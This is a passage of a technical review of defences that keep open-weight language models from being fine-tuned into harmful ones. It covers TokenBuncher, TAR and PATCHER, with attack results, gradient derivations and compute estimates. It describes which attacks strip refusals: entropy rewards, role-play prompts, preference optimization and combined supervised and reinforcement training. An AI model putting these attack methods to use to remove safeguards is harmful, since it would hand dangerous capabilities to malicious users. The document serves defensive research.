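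The reasoning model in the last row, which DeepSeek trained to work through a problem before answering, is an exception. It answered 37.4% of the StrongREJECT requests harmfully before any attack. TokenBuncher lowered this to 12.1%, and the rate was 12.5% after the attack. The defence therefore resisted the attack but left some of the model's existing harmful behaviour in place, probably because it rewards certainty instead of safety. A developer would need to fix the refusals before applying TokenBuncher.

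The main attacks also favoured the defence because the attacker's 4,000 training requests resembled the defender's 10,000, as both sets came from BeaverTails. The requests in the final tests came from elsewhere.

Feng and colleagues removed the Token Noiser and repeated the GRPO attack on Qwen2.5-7B to separate the effects of the two mechanisms. They also ran an attack that rewards entropy as well as harmfulness, which directly targets the principle behind the defence. All figures were measured after the attack.

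| Attack | Token Noiser | Harmful score, StrongREJECT | WMDP-evil | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reward | No | 2.2% | 46.7% | 89.0% |
| Harmful reward | Yes | 0.3% | 8.0% | 68.8% |
| Harmful reward plus entropy | No | 71.9% | 39.2% | 87.8% |
| Harmful reward plus entropy | Yes | 1.6% | 6.6% | 58.4% |

Low entropy was therefore enough against an attacker who ignored the defence, but it gave almost no protection against one who rewarded variety, so the Token Noiser was needed there. Even in the simpler attack, the version without noise scored 46.7% on WMDP-evil while almost never giving a harmful answer to the StrongREJECT requests. The attack had removed refusals for malicious multiple-choice questions but not for open-ended requests, so a test that used only open-ended requests would have missed the change.

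The Token Noiser makes the attack damage the model's abilities. GSM8K accuracy fell from 87.6% to 68.8% after the ordinary attack and to 58.4% after the one that rewarded entropy. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) divides defences against supervised attackers into "anchoring", which stops the model from learning harmful behaviour, and "self-destruction", which lets it learn but damages its abilities. TokenBuncher does both, using low entropy for anchoring and noise for self-destruction. A model that scores 58.4% on GSM8K is still far from useless, so most of the protection in these tests came from the model continuing to refuse harmful requests or answering them with nonsense.

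A customer with legitimate aims might also trigger part of the collapse if their training data include some requests that the model refuses. Feng and colleagues tested training on a mixture of 90% mathematics problems and 10% harmful requests, and the model gave harmful answers to at most 0.25% of the test requests. They report no mathematics score for that run, so it is unknown whether the model still learned from the mathematics problems.

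### Attackers who know about the defence

Feng and colleagues also tried other attacks on TokenBuncher, mostly using Qwen2.5-7B. When they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, the harmful score on the StrongREJECT requests peaked at 3.1%. At the highest temperature, the rollouts began to contain random characters. An attack that rewarded compliance only when a trigger word appeared in the request also failed, with harmful scores below 1%.

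Larger groups should help an attacker, since each contains more chances for an unusual answer. Feng and colleagues tested groups of 8 and 16 and found harmful scores of at most 1.6%. Because of memory limits, they reduced the number of prompts per step in proportion, so the attacker always had 128 rollouts per step, whether in 32 groups of four or 8 groups of 16. The test therefore shows that dividing the same number of rollouts into larger groups doesn't help. It doesn't cover an attacker who generates ten or a hundred times as many rollouts per step, which takes more time or hardware but no new method.

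Longer attacks of 200 and 500 steps also left the harmful score below 2%. Attack length is worth testing because Zloczower and colleagues found that longer attacks undermine defences against supervised attackers. They applied six such defences, including Booster and CTRAP, to four models, and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Some defences held up better than others, and in several runs the model also lost general ability, but in most cases the defence had only delayed the attack.

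When a model's answers are identical, a reinforcement-learning attacker gains less from extra steps, which only give more chances of seeing an unusual answer. The defence held for 500 steps of 128 rollouts each, or 64,000 chances. On the 7B model, 500 steps take a little over eight GPU hours at the pace of the 100-step attack. That is still far less compute than it takes to teach a raw pretrained model to follow instructions, so the tests cover only a small part of the compute budgets that a determined attacker would consider.

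The most successful reinforcement-learning attack on TokenBuncher used requests from another collection, Sorry-Bench, which Feng and colleagues sorted by how much they differed from the defender's data. Plainly worded requests and requests full of slang or misspellings produced harmful scores below 2%. Requests that used invented scenarios, role-play or misrepresentation produced scores of 13.5% on HarmBench and 14.1% on StrongREJECT.

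These percentages may understate the failure. Llama-3.1-70B rated how useful each answer would be to someone with the harmful aim, and answers to the HarmBench requests after this attack averaged 5.3 out of 10. A refusal scores zero, so at least half of the answers must have been of some use by that measure. Ordinary Qwen2.5-7B averaged 4.2 with no defence and no attack, and TokenBuncher had reduced that to 1.0. The result was better on the StrongREJECT requests, where the average after the attack was 2.2.

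When Feng and colleagues added a tenth of these unfamiliar requests to the defence data and trained for 100 more steps, the harmful scores fell to 0.5% and 0.0%. A developer can therefore close a known gap, as TAR's developers did with the attacker who switched from harmless to forbidden text. The result doesn't show that the repaired model would withstand another style of request missing from the defence data. An attacker only has to find a kind of request on which the model is still uncertain, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of the defence data limits the protection.

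Attackers who combine supervised training with reinforcement learning pose a more basic challenge. The supervised stage can teach the model compliant answers that it would never have sampled, and the reinforcement-learning stage can then select among them. The Token Noiser may not slow the supervised stage much, because a token with a probability of one in 13 million contributes a loss of about 16, which gives a very strong signal to raise that probability.

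Feng and colleagues tested this combination with up to 2,000 steps of supervised training, followed by 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The attacker got the model to give harmful answers again, but its scores on GSM8K and MATH fell. When they added the part of SEAM that ties harmful training to a loss of ability, even a little supervised training considerably reduced the model's mathematical skill. They conclude that an attacker could match the harmfulness of an undefended model only with a severe loss of ability.

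It is hard to tell how much of that loss comes from TokenBuncher. The comparison is with an undefended model after reinforcement learning alone, but supervised training at the same learning rate removed most of an undefended model's GSM8K accuracy. A fair comparison would put an undefended model through both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues warn that existing defences against supervised attackers are imperfect and that TokenBuncher is no "silver bullet".

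Neither paper tests an attacker who edits the weights directly to suppress refusals, as Kuo and colleagues did with SEAM. That attack samples no rollouts and needs no reward, so the entropy argument does not apply to it. It could still fail against TokenBuncher if the scrambled ranking beneath the refusals turns the model's answers into nonsense, but this would need testing.

### When a program gives the reward

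Both defences were tested only against learned rewards, which score how harmful an answer is. A program that checks whether an agent completed a task is a harder test. Reinforcement learning still depends on variety in the model's answers, and Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report more generally in *Exploration Hacking* that it can fail to bring out an ability if the model doesn't explore it. But a model that lacks a skill usually still succeeds occasionally, and rare successes are a different obstacle from identical answers.

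Suppose a model completes a task in 0.1% of its rollouts, and the program gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. A group of 16 contains at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^{16}\approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6% of the time. The other 98.4% of groups earn identical rewards and teach the model nothing. When a success does appear, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.9$, so GRPO reinforces it strongly.

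| Success rate per rollout | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Expected successes in 64,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5% | 6,400 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 640 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 64 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.06 |

Learning is slow at first and then speeds up, because each reinforced success makes the next more likely. A model that starts at a 0.1% success rate gets an informative group about once in 63 groups. If training raises the rate to 1%, about one group in seven is informative, and at 10% most are. The missing skill therefore delays the attacker, and the length of the delay depends on how many rollouts the attacker can run. At one success in a million rollouts, an attacker with 64,000 rollouts would probably see no successes, and the model would learn nothing from the reward. An attacker may also be able to choose easier tasks of the same kind, on which the model succeeds more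 often.

These figures simplify by assuming that rollouts are independent and that the task has a single success rate. Real training sets mix tasks of different difficulty, and learning starts with the easier ones. The figures still give developers a target, which is to push the success rate on every task that could serve as a starting point well below one divided by the number of rollouts in the attacker's budget.

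Suppressing entropy could, in principle, take away the signal reinforcement learning needs. A model that always tried the same failing sequence of commands would earn identical rewards and learn nothing. TokenBuncher doesn't suppress entropy on agent tasks, because it does so only on requests the developer has put in the harmful set. On harmless requests, it keeps the model's predictions, including their variety, close to what they were.

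Feng and colleagues tested whether a model defended with TokenBuncher can still be trained on harmless tasks. When they trained a defended Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with GRPO, its accuracy rose about as fast as the undefended model's. Supervised training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target, also worked about as well as without the defence. After either kind of harmless training, or after 2,500 steps of preference optimization on a dataset of human choices, a harmful reinforcement-learning attack still produced harmful scores below 1%.

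Most developers want an open-weight model that can still be trained on harmless tasks, and allowing this is one of TokenBuncher's main advantages over the earlier defences. It is a weakness if the goal is to limit the model's agency, because an attacker and a legitimate customer would train an agent on the same harmless tasks. TokenBuncher would probably let both succeed. Reward Neutralization would do the same, since it trains the model only on openly harmful requests.

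A developer could extend the harmful set to cover agent tasks in general. The model's choice of next action would then have to be nearly deterministic whenever it used a command line or a browser, even after an action had failed, and this would make it a poor agent for everyone. Customers could also no longer improve it with reinforcement learning. These losses might be acceptable for a model not meant to act as an agent, such as one published for translation or summarising. With a general-purpose model, the developer would give up much of the model's value, and an attacker might still teach it the harmful skill from demonstrations.

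## Putting a reinforcement-learning attacker inside defence training

TokenBuncher and Cao's Reward Neutralization leave reinforcement learning with little to reinforce, but neither trains against a simulated attack. A developer could instead keep TAR's inner and outer loops and have the simulated attacker use reinforcement learning. A search found no published defence that does this to a model's weights, though one may exist. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also calls defences against harmful reinforcement learning underexplored. Its defence is for a company that trains models for its customers. The company mixes a few harmful answers into the model's rollouts and reverses the rewards if the customer's scorer prefers the harmful ones. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can leave this check out.

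### Why the exact gradient has a second term

Let $\tau$ stand for all the rollouts that the attacker samples during the attack, and let $\delta(\theta,\tau)$ be the attack vector that results from training on them. Apart from the retain loss, which stays as it was in TAR, the developer wants to minimise

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_\theta}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta+\delta(\theta,\tau))\big],$$

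where $P_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the attacker samples exactly these rollouts. For an attack of one GRPO step on one prompt, $\tau$ is a group of $K$ answers and $\delta=\eta\sum_k A_k\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$.

This problem differs from TAR's because $P_\theta$ depends on $\theta$. The attacker samples its training data from the defended model, so every change to $\theta$ also changes what the attacker will train on.

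The expectation is a sum over all possible $\tau$ of $P_\theta(\tau)$ times the loss after the attack. Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms. Since $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$, they are

$$\nabla F=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\Big(I+\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta+\delta)\Big]}_{\text{displacement term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta+\delta)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)\big]}_{\text{sampling term}}.$$

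TAR approximates only the displacement term, which improves the defender's outcome for rollouts the attack has already sampled. The sampling term makes rollouts that lead to damaging attacks less likely. In a multi-step attack, the weights that produce later rollouts depend on earlier updates, so calculating either term exactly requires differentiating through the whole attack.

A model with one adjustable parameter shows how much the sampling term can matter. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds that the model complies with a harmful request, and start with a 1% chance of complying. The attacker samples four answers. Suppose that if the group contains both refusals and compliant answers, which happens about 3.9% of the time, the attack raises the log-odds by 5, bringing the chance of complying to 60%. If all four answers are alike, the attack changes nothing. The developer wants to lower the expected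 chance of complying after the attack. The slope of this expected chance with respect to $\theta$ is about 0.042, of which 0.019 comes from the displacement term and 0.023 from the sampling term. A developer who ignored the sampling term would therefore compute less than half of the slope.

The displacement term's share of the slope shrinks further if the attack is stronger. With a jump of 10, a mixed group brings compliance to 99.6%, and the share is only about a fifth. The attacked model is so likely to comply that a small change in its starting point makes almost no difference, and the developer gains far more by preventing mixed groups. Both terms have the same sign in this example, so the incomplete slope still has the right sign. In a network with billions of weights, the two terms may point in different directions.

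### How meta-reinforcement learning handled it

Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning, who train models to master a new task after a few attempts, faced the same two terms. *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how they adapted MAML. The model attempts a task, takes a training step with the policy-gradient method REINFORCE, and attempts the task again with the new weights. The outer loop uses TRPO, which limits how much one update can change the model's behaviour, to adjust the starting weights so that the later attempts go better.

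According to *MAME* (2019), a paper on exploration in this setting, the original method improves the policy after the update but neglects the sampling term. It finds a policy that adapts quickly when given useful experience, but doesn't train the policy to gather that experience. A defender wants the opposite, a starting policy from whose attempts an attacker learns as little as possible. Neglecting the sampling term would hurt the defender too, because the policy would never learn to withhold useful rollouts.

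The sampling term is easy to lose because of how software computes gradients. REINFORCE multiplies the advantage of each action $a$ by $\log\pi_\theta(a)$. Differentiating once gives the correct update. The outer loop has to differentiate again, and it then gets only $\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(a)$, as though the model would have chosen the same actions whatever its weights. The repair is to replace the logarithm with the ratio $\pi_\theta(a)/\pi_{\theta_o}(a)$, where $\theta_o$ is a frozen copy of the weights that sampled the action. At $\theta=\theta_o$ the first derivative is unchanged, and the second is

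$$\frac{\nabla^2\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}=\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(a)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)^{\top}.$$

The extra product carries the effect of the weights on the choice of action.

DiCE, the Infinitely Differentiable Monte-Carlo Estimator, uses this kind of construction to give correct derivatives of any order, crediting each reward to all the actions that came before it. The resulting gradients are very noisy. ProMP (Proximal Meta-Policy Search) reduces the noise but introduces a slight bias. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives ProMP's objective, in which each action's ratio multiplies only that action's advantage. ProMP also clips the outer update, as PPO does, and penalises the policy for drifting from its earlier version.

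*Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) compared these estimators on simulated walking robots. In each iteration the model adapted to 40 tasks, taking one step per task based on 20 attempts. ProMP beat the MAML version, and DiCE generally did worst, possibly because its estimates are noisy. The paper concludes that a "first-order" estimate is close to the best available in these experiments. "First-order" here refers to how many terms of a series the estimate keeps. ProMP is first-order in this sense but still differentiates through the inner step, which TAR does not, so the result is not evidence for TAR's shortcut.

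These networks were small and adapted in a single step. An attack on a language model runs for a hundred steps or more, and each step would require second derivatives with respect to billions of weights. The earlier results still give a developer some reason to prefer a slightly biased but stable gradient estimate over an unbiased but noisy one.

### Treating the attack as a fixed displacement

TAR's straight-through shortcut avoids the second derivatives because it treats $\delta$ as a constant. The developer can run GRPO on a copy of the model with ordinary training software and subtract the original weights from the result to get $\delta$. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it could come from a classifier, a program that runs tests, or a person.

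The shortcut drops the sampling term, but a developer could restore it in two ways. The first is to estimate it directly by running several attacks from the same weights, then lowering the probability of the first rollouts from attacks that did more damage than average. Each attack contributes only one number, so the estimate would be noisy unless the developer ran many attacks. The second takes less compute and adds TokenBuncher's entropy reward, computed on the unattacked weights. If the model already refuses, lower entropy makes mixed groups rarer, as the sampling term would. The simulated attack would then be needed only against attackers who find a compliant answer anyway. TokenBuncher uses its noise objective against those attackers, and it would be worth testing whether a simulated attack works better.

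Besides the compute needed to generate rollouts, the shortcut leaves two problems unsolved. The first is that attacks starting from the same weights can have very different outcomes. In the one-number example, 96% of attacks change nothing, and a defence update based on one of them teaches the model nothing about tampering. A similar problem arose in *MAGIC* (2026), a defence against harmful prompts that trains one model to rewrite harmful requests so that they get past another model's refusals. The attacking model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at first refused to rewrite them, so the researchers gave it supervised training on example attacks before starting reinforcement learning. A developer who simulates tampering could likewise begin each attack with a few supervised steps, so that the later rollouts contain something to reinforce.

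Even successful attacks may be too similar to each other. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains an attacking and a defending model together with GRPO, again through prompts, and reports that GRPO tends to collapse the variety of the attacks, which may leave the defender open to unfamiliar ones. An attacker that tampers with weights could likewise settle on one style of compliant answer in every simulation, and the defence would then learn to block that style. Methods that work through prompts also avoid the hardest part of the problem, because the attack doesn't change the defender's weights. *MAGIC*, for example, can freeze the attacker, train the defender against it, and then swap roles.

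The other problem is that the real attacker may differ from the simulated one. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one part of the attack at a time: the harmful data, the fine-tuning method, or the model's initialization. They found that existing defences overfit to the attacker their developers had simulated, and that tests close to that attacker hide the weakness. With reinforcement learning, the reward can differ too. A developer who simulates an attacker with one classifier of harmful text doesn't know whether a real attacker will use another classifier, a language model that grades usefulness, or an answer key.

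### PATCHER: reusing one long attack

TAR runs a new simulated attack for every outer update. These attacks take up the largest share of its compute, and they would need much more if each had to generate thousands of answers. PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), saves compute by running a longer attack and reusing it many times. Its simulated attacker is supervised, but the savings do not depend on the attacker being supervised.

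PATCHER alternates between attack and defence. In the attack stage, the developer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 300 steps on harmful questions with harmful answers. This gives an attack vector $\delta$. In the defence stage, the developer holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the original weights 1,000 times to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta+\delta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}),$$

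where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}$ contains safe answers to harmful questions and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The loss is low if the model answers safely both as released and with the attack vector added to its weights. The developer then attacks the improved model again, and stops after 15 rounds.

This schedule uses 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defence updates, or 0.3 per update, while TAR uses 64 per update. The loss is also simpler than TAR's and much like ordinary supervised training on refusals.

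Two propositions justify the design. They concern the error $\sigma$, the distance between the gradient that the defence uses and the exact one, as a fraction of the exact gradient's length. For a real attack of $T_{\text{test}}$ steps and a simulated one of $T_{\text{train}}$ steps, no longer than the real one, the first proposition says that, for a small learning rate $\eta$,

$$\sigma\lesssim\eta\,\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big).$$

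$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful loss and the safe loss can change, and $G$ limits how large the harmful gradient is relative to the safe one. The part of the error with $M_-$ comes from not differentiating through the attack, and longer simulations don't reduce it. The other part disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one. By the second proposition, using the same attack vector for $k$ updates adds only about $\eta^2M_-M_+Tk$ to the error, where $T$ is the length of the attack.

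The strength of this error limit depends on constants that nobody has measured. With the paper's learning rate of 0.00001, a simulated attack of 300 steps and a real one of 2,000, the error is at most about 4% if all the constants are 1. If $M_-$ and $M_+$ are 30, the limit exceeds 100%, and the propositions no longer guarantee that each update helps. Reusing attack vectors adds little error in either case, under 3 percentage points with the larger constants, $T=300$ and $k=1{,}000$. So the propositions support reusing attack vectors more firmly than they support the shortcut itself. They also assume plain gradient descent and an attacker with the same data as the simulation, whereas the experiments use the AdamW optimizer and various datasets.

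### What PATCHER achieved

The main tests of PATCHER used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model trained to follow instructions but not trained for safety. The baseline was plain safety training on the same safe answers. The attacker then fine-tuned each model for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for attacks using harmful data from three sources. The attacks that PATCHER simulated during defence training used a different part of the BeaverTails collection. The last two columns give the resources used for the defence training.

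| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 1.00 | 35.0 |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% | 3.32 | 54.3 |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% | 2.50 | 70.6 |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% | 2.25 | 44.1 |

PATCHER cut the attack's success rate by two thirds on familiar data. When the attack used PKU-SafeRLHF instead, it succeeded twice as often, and with Toxic-DPO the defence was barely better than plain safety training. Li and colleagues describe this overfitting.

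TAR is probably better than its result suggests, because its recipe for refusals protects refusals that a model already has, and these models had no safety training to begin with. On Llama-3-8B, the largest model tested, the researchers ran out of memory and used the TAR model that its developers had released. The attack success rate there was still 56.4% for PATCHER, the best of the three, compared with 80.8% for TAR and 90.7% for plain safety training.

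A parallel version runs the attacks on separate GPUs while the defence continues with a slightly outdated attack vector. It took 1.55 hours instead of 2.25 and used 91 GB of memory in total. The success rate on AdvBench was nearly the same, at 19.0%, but on a set of BeaverTails requests it rose from 18.1% to 26.1%.

Simulating attacks takes only a small part of PATCHER's training time. Plain safety training took an hour for 15,000 steps, so 4,500 attack steps should take about 0.3 hours. Most of the remaining time goes to computing the defence loss, which needs one pass through the model with the attack vector and another without it. An attacker that needs more compute would therefore add much less to the total time than it would in TAR.

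PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated attack steps and improved quickly up to 300, after which the gains shrank. Using each attack vector for 200 updates instead of 1,000 lowered the attack success rate on AdvBench from 18.2% to 8.8%. Using each vector for 500 updates gave a rate of 11.0% and required less than half as many simulated attacks as using it for 200.

The size of PATCHER's lead over plain safety training depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The main judge, Qwen3-Max, scored answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Averaged over AdvBench and two other sets of requests, 51% of attacks succeeded against plain safety training and 21% against PATCHER. When four other language models judged answers to the same requests, the rates were 13.5% to 21.6% for plain safety training and 10.2% to 16.9% for PATCHER, a lead of only three to six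 points. A student with a computer-science background labelled a sample by hand and agreed with about three quarters to four fifths of Qwen3-Max's "harmful" verdicts. Nobody checked the other judges this way. PATCHER came first with all five judges, but the 30-point lead is the most favourable estimate.

### The nearest thing to a reinforcement-learning test

The paper contains no reinforcement-learning attack, but two of its attacks, like reinforcement learning, make the model's own refusals less likely. In one, the attacker collects refusals from the defended model and trains the model against them. The other uses direct preference optimization, with harmful answers as the preferred texts and the model's refusals as the rejected ones. Both are followed by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so that every attack has 2,000 steps in total. The table gives average success rates over the three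 sets of requests, with some supervised attacks for comparison.

| Attack | Plain safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, default settings | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Supervised, learning rate five times higher | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Supervised with LoRA, same higher learning rate | 73.9% | 63.3% |
| 200 steps against refusals, then supervised | 21.3% | 28.1% |
| 500 steps against refusals, then supervised | 36.5% | 29.9% |
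| Preference optimization ($\beta=0.1$), then supervised | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Preference optimization ($\beta=0.5$), then supervised | 40.7% | 42.1% |

Against a preference-optimization attack, PATCHER was no better than plain safety training. The PATCHER paper reports that harmful answers did not become much more probable during the attack, but safe answers were much less probable after 500 steps. The researchers infer that preference optimization breaks a model's refusals by moving its weights in a different direction from the attack PATCHER had simulated, and that PATCHER had protected only the simulated direction. They suggest simulating attackers with several different losses.

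This is the best available evidence on whether a supervised simulation prepares a model for reinforcement learning, and it is discouraging. Preference optimization, like GRPO, gives as much weight to pushing refusals down as to pushing harmful answers up. But a preference attacker is given harmful answers, while a GRPO attacker has to find them by sampling. The paper also doesn't report how much results vary between runs for these attacks, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

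### Choices for a simulated reinforcement-learning attacker

A developer could replace the 300 supervised steps in PATCHER's schedule with a GRPO run. Feng and colleagues found that earlier defences lost nearly all their effect within the first 50 steps of a 100-step GRPO attack, so an inner loop of 50 to 100 steps would be a reasonable start. The developer would first need to confirm that the attack succeeds on an undefended copy of the model, since training against an attack that doesn't work even there would not improve the defence.

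The most faithful version samples new rollouts at every attack step. Only this version reproduces how an attack stalls while every rollout is a refusal, then speeds up once a compliant one appears. With the 128 rollouts per step that Feng and colleagues used, a 100-step attack needs 12,800 rollouts, so running 15 attacks per defence update instead of one raises the total to 192,000.

PATCHER's proof that reusing an attack vector causes little error does not carry over to reinforcement-learning attacks, though. It relies on the vector changing only slightly when the starting weights do, and with sampled rollouts the vector can jump from zero to a large value. A reused vector can also become outdated. If the defence has made compliance much rarer since the attack, the old vector represents an attack that would now seldom get started. Training against it is still useful in case an attacker gets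 lucky, but it would not reveal weak points that have opened up since. Reusing each vector for 200 updates instead of 1,000 would limit the problem but take five times as much compute for attacks.

The defence can also store the rollouts from one simulated attack and train later attackers on them. GRPO can correct for old data by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but this works only while the ratios stay close to 1. If the defence lowers the probability of every token in a 300-token answer by 2%, the probability of the whole answer falls to $0.98^{300}\approx0.002$ of what it was. The defended model would hardly ever produce that answer, so an attacker that keeps training on it is in effect doing supervised training with examples weighted by reward. Stored rollouts are therefore best used in the steps immediately after an attack, when the model has barely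 changed.

Preference pairs take even less compute. The developer pairs a harmful answer from a dataset with a refusal that the current model has just written, and lets the attacker run direct preference optimization on the pairs. This needs no reward model and very little generation. Because PATCHER is weak against this attack, it is the first thing to add to a supervised simulation, even for a developer who lacks the compute for reinforcement learning. It would not prepare the model for an attacker who succeeds by exploring, so a developer should still run some attacks with new rollouts, perhaps one for every few rounds of preference pairs.

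Training against a simulated attacker with one reward would probably produce a defence against only that reward. To protect refusals, the developer could vary the classifier that supplies the reward from attack to attack, and sometimes use a language model that grades how useful an answer is. Some simulated attacks should also reward entropy as well as harm, since an attacker who did this defeated TokenBuncher when Feng and colleagues removed the defence's noise objective. To stop an attacker from restoring removed knowledge, the reward used in training has to come from questions with an answer key. Tamirisa and colleagues found that adding one missing type of attacker to TAR improved its resistance to other types as well, which suggests that training against a few well-chosen rewards might also protect against others.

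The outer loss also needs to change. TAR's version for refusals measures whether the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer from a dataset. A model attacked with reinforcement learning learns to comply in its own words, so it could still prefer the refusal to the dataset's answer while answering every harmful request. The developer could fix this by using the attacked model's own compliant answers as the rejected texts in the loss. These could come from the last rollouts of the simulated attack, which the scorer has already graded, so no extra sampling or grading would be needed.

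## What simulating reinforcement-learning attacks would cost

A simulated reinforcement-learning attacker has to write its own training data, and the developer pays for every token. The number of tokens is

$$N\times S\times Q\times K\times L,$$

where $N$ is the number of simulated attacks, $S$ the number of steps in each attack, $Q$ the number of prompts per step, $K$ the number of rollouts per prompt and $L$ the number of tokens per rollout.

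Nobody appears to have published such a defence, so the totals below for simulated attacks are estimates based on settings and run times published for other purposes. The figures for real training runs come from published reports of those runs.

### Short answers from a small model

Feng and colleagues attacked their models for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and four rollouts per prompt, for a total of 12,800 rollouts. At 1,024 tokens each, that is about 13 million tokens. They used 1,024 tokens as the answer limit when training their own defence, and the estimate assumes that the attack had the same limit and that every answer reached it, though real answers would often be shorter. The run time is more reliable because they measured it. One attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 50 minutes on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 1.67 GPU hours.

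PATCHER's schedule needs 15 simulated attacks, while TAR's needs 100 for refusals and 750 for removed knowledge. The rent in the table assumes $2 per GPU hour, the price that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses for the H800. The H800 is a less capable GPU, so the true cost may be higher.

| Simulated attacks on a 7B model | Tokens (estimate) | GPU hours (estimate) | Rent (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 197 million | 25 | $50 |
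| 100 | 1.3 billion | 167 | $330 |
| 750 | 9.8 billion | 1,250 | $2,500 |

These sums are small for a company but can be large compared with the rest of the work on a 7B model. Of the instruction-tuning projects that Feng and colleagues list, the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 used the least compute, at 500 GPU hours. Fifteen attacks would add 5% to that total, while 750 would take two and a half times as many GPU hours as the project.

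Simulating reinforcement-learning attacks would also become the largest part of the running time of a defence like PATCHER. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, the defence took 2.25 hours on a 1.5B model, and the supervised attacks probably accounted for only about 0.3 of those hours. If the other two hours grow in proportion to the model's size, they become about nine hours for a 7B model, compared with 25 for the reinforcement-learning attacks.

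### From tokens to compute

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for converting tokens into arithmetic operations. Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on that token takes six. In GRPO, the model writes the token (two operations), a reference copy may read it to compute the penalty for drifting from that copy (two more), and the model trains on it (six). A rollout token therefore takes up to ten operations per parameter, five thirds as many as a pretraining token.

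The formula leaves out the compute used to score answers, which Wilhelm and Kao (2026) count separately in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*. They trained a 3B model on mathematics with GRPO and looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget. The best runs spent about 72% of the budget on weight updates when a simple rule gave the rewards, but only about 44% when a 7B reward model graded the answers, partly because the grading used some of the budget.

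Feng and colleagues kept the compute for scoring low by using a small, fast classifier. A large language model would need much more. For example, a 70B model that read each answer once and gave a short verdict would take about 140 billion operations per token. Everything else in an attack on a 7B model takes 70 billion, so the grader would triple the compute for the attack. A developer who used the large grader in one attack out of five, to vary the rewards, would need about 40% more compute overall.

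The number of operations is also a poor guide to how long an attack takes. In the formula, generating the rollouts accounts for only a fifth of the operations, but *R³L* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, reports that it takes up most of the time in each step. When a 4B model practised household tasks in a text-based game, generating the rollouts for one step took between 11 and 23 minutes on two servers with eight GPUs each, depending on the training method. Generation is slow because a model has to write tokens one after another, which leaves much of a GPU's capacity idle, whereas it can train on all the tokens of an answer at once.

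### Tasks that need tools

An attacker who wants an autonomous agent needs much longer rollouts, because each one contains many actions and their results. With 50,000 tokens per rollout and the other settings unchanged, one attack needs 640 million tokens and fifteen need 9.6 billion. At the speed of the attack on the 7B model, one attack would take about 81 GPU hours and fifteen about 1,200.

The assumed length is plausible. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models to plan trips using up to 60 tool calls and 30,000 tokens. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training agents that search for information, allowed 131,072 tokens in its supervised stage.

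The reinforcement-learning stage in *Glasseek* used the same number of rollouts as the estimate above, with 100 steps, 16 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. Training a 9B model took about 48 hours on 32 GPUs, or 1,536 GPU hours. That is nearly 15 times the estimate, which predicts only about 105 GPU hours after adjusting for the larger model. Longer rollouts can't explain the whole gap, because the estimate would rise only by a factor of 2.6 even if every rollout had been 131,072 tokens long. Waiting for search results and for the slowest rollouts in each batch may account for some of the rest. For agents, developers should therefore base their compute budgets on measured runs, not token counts.

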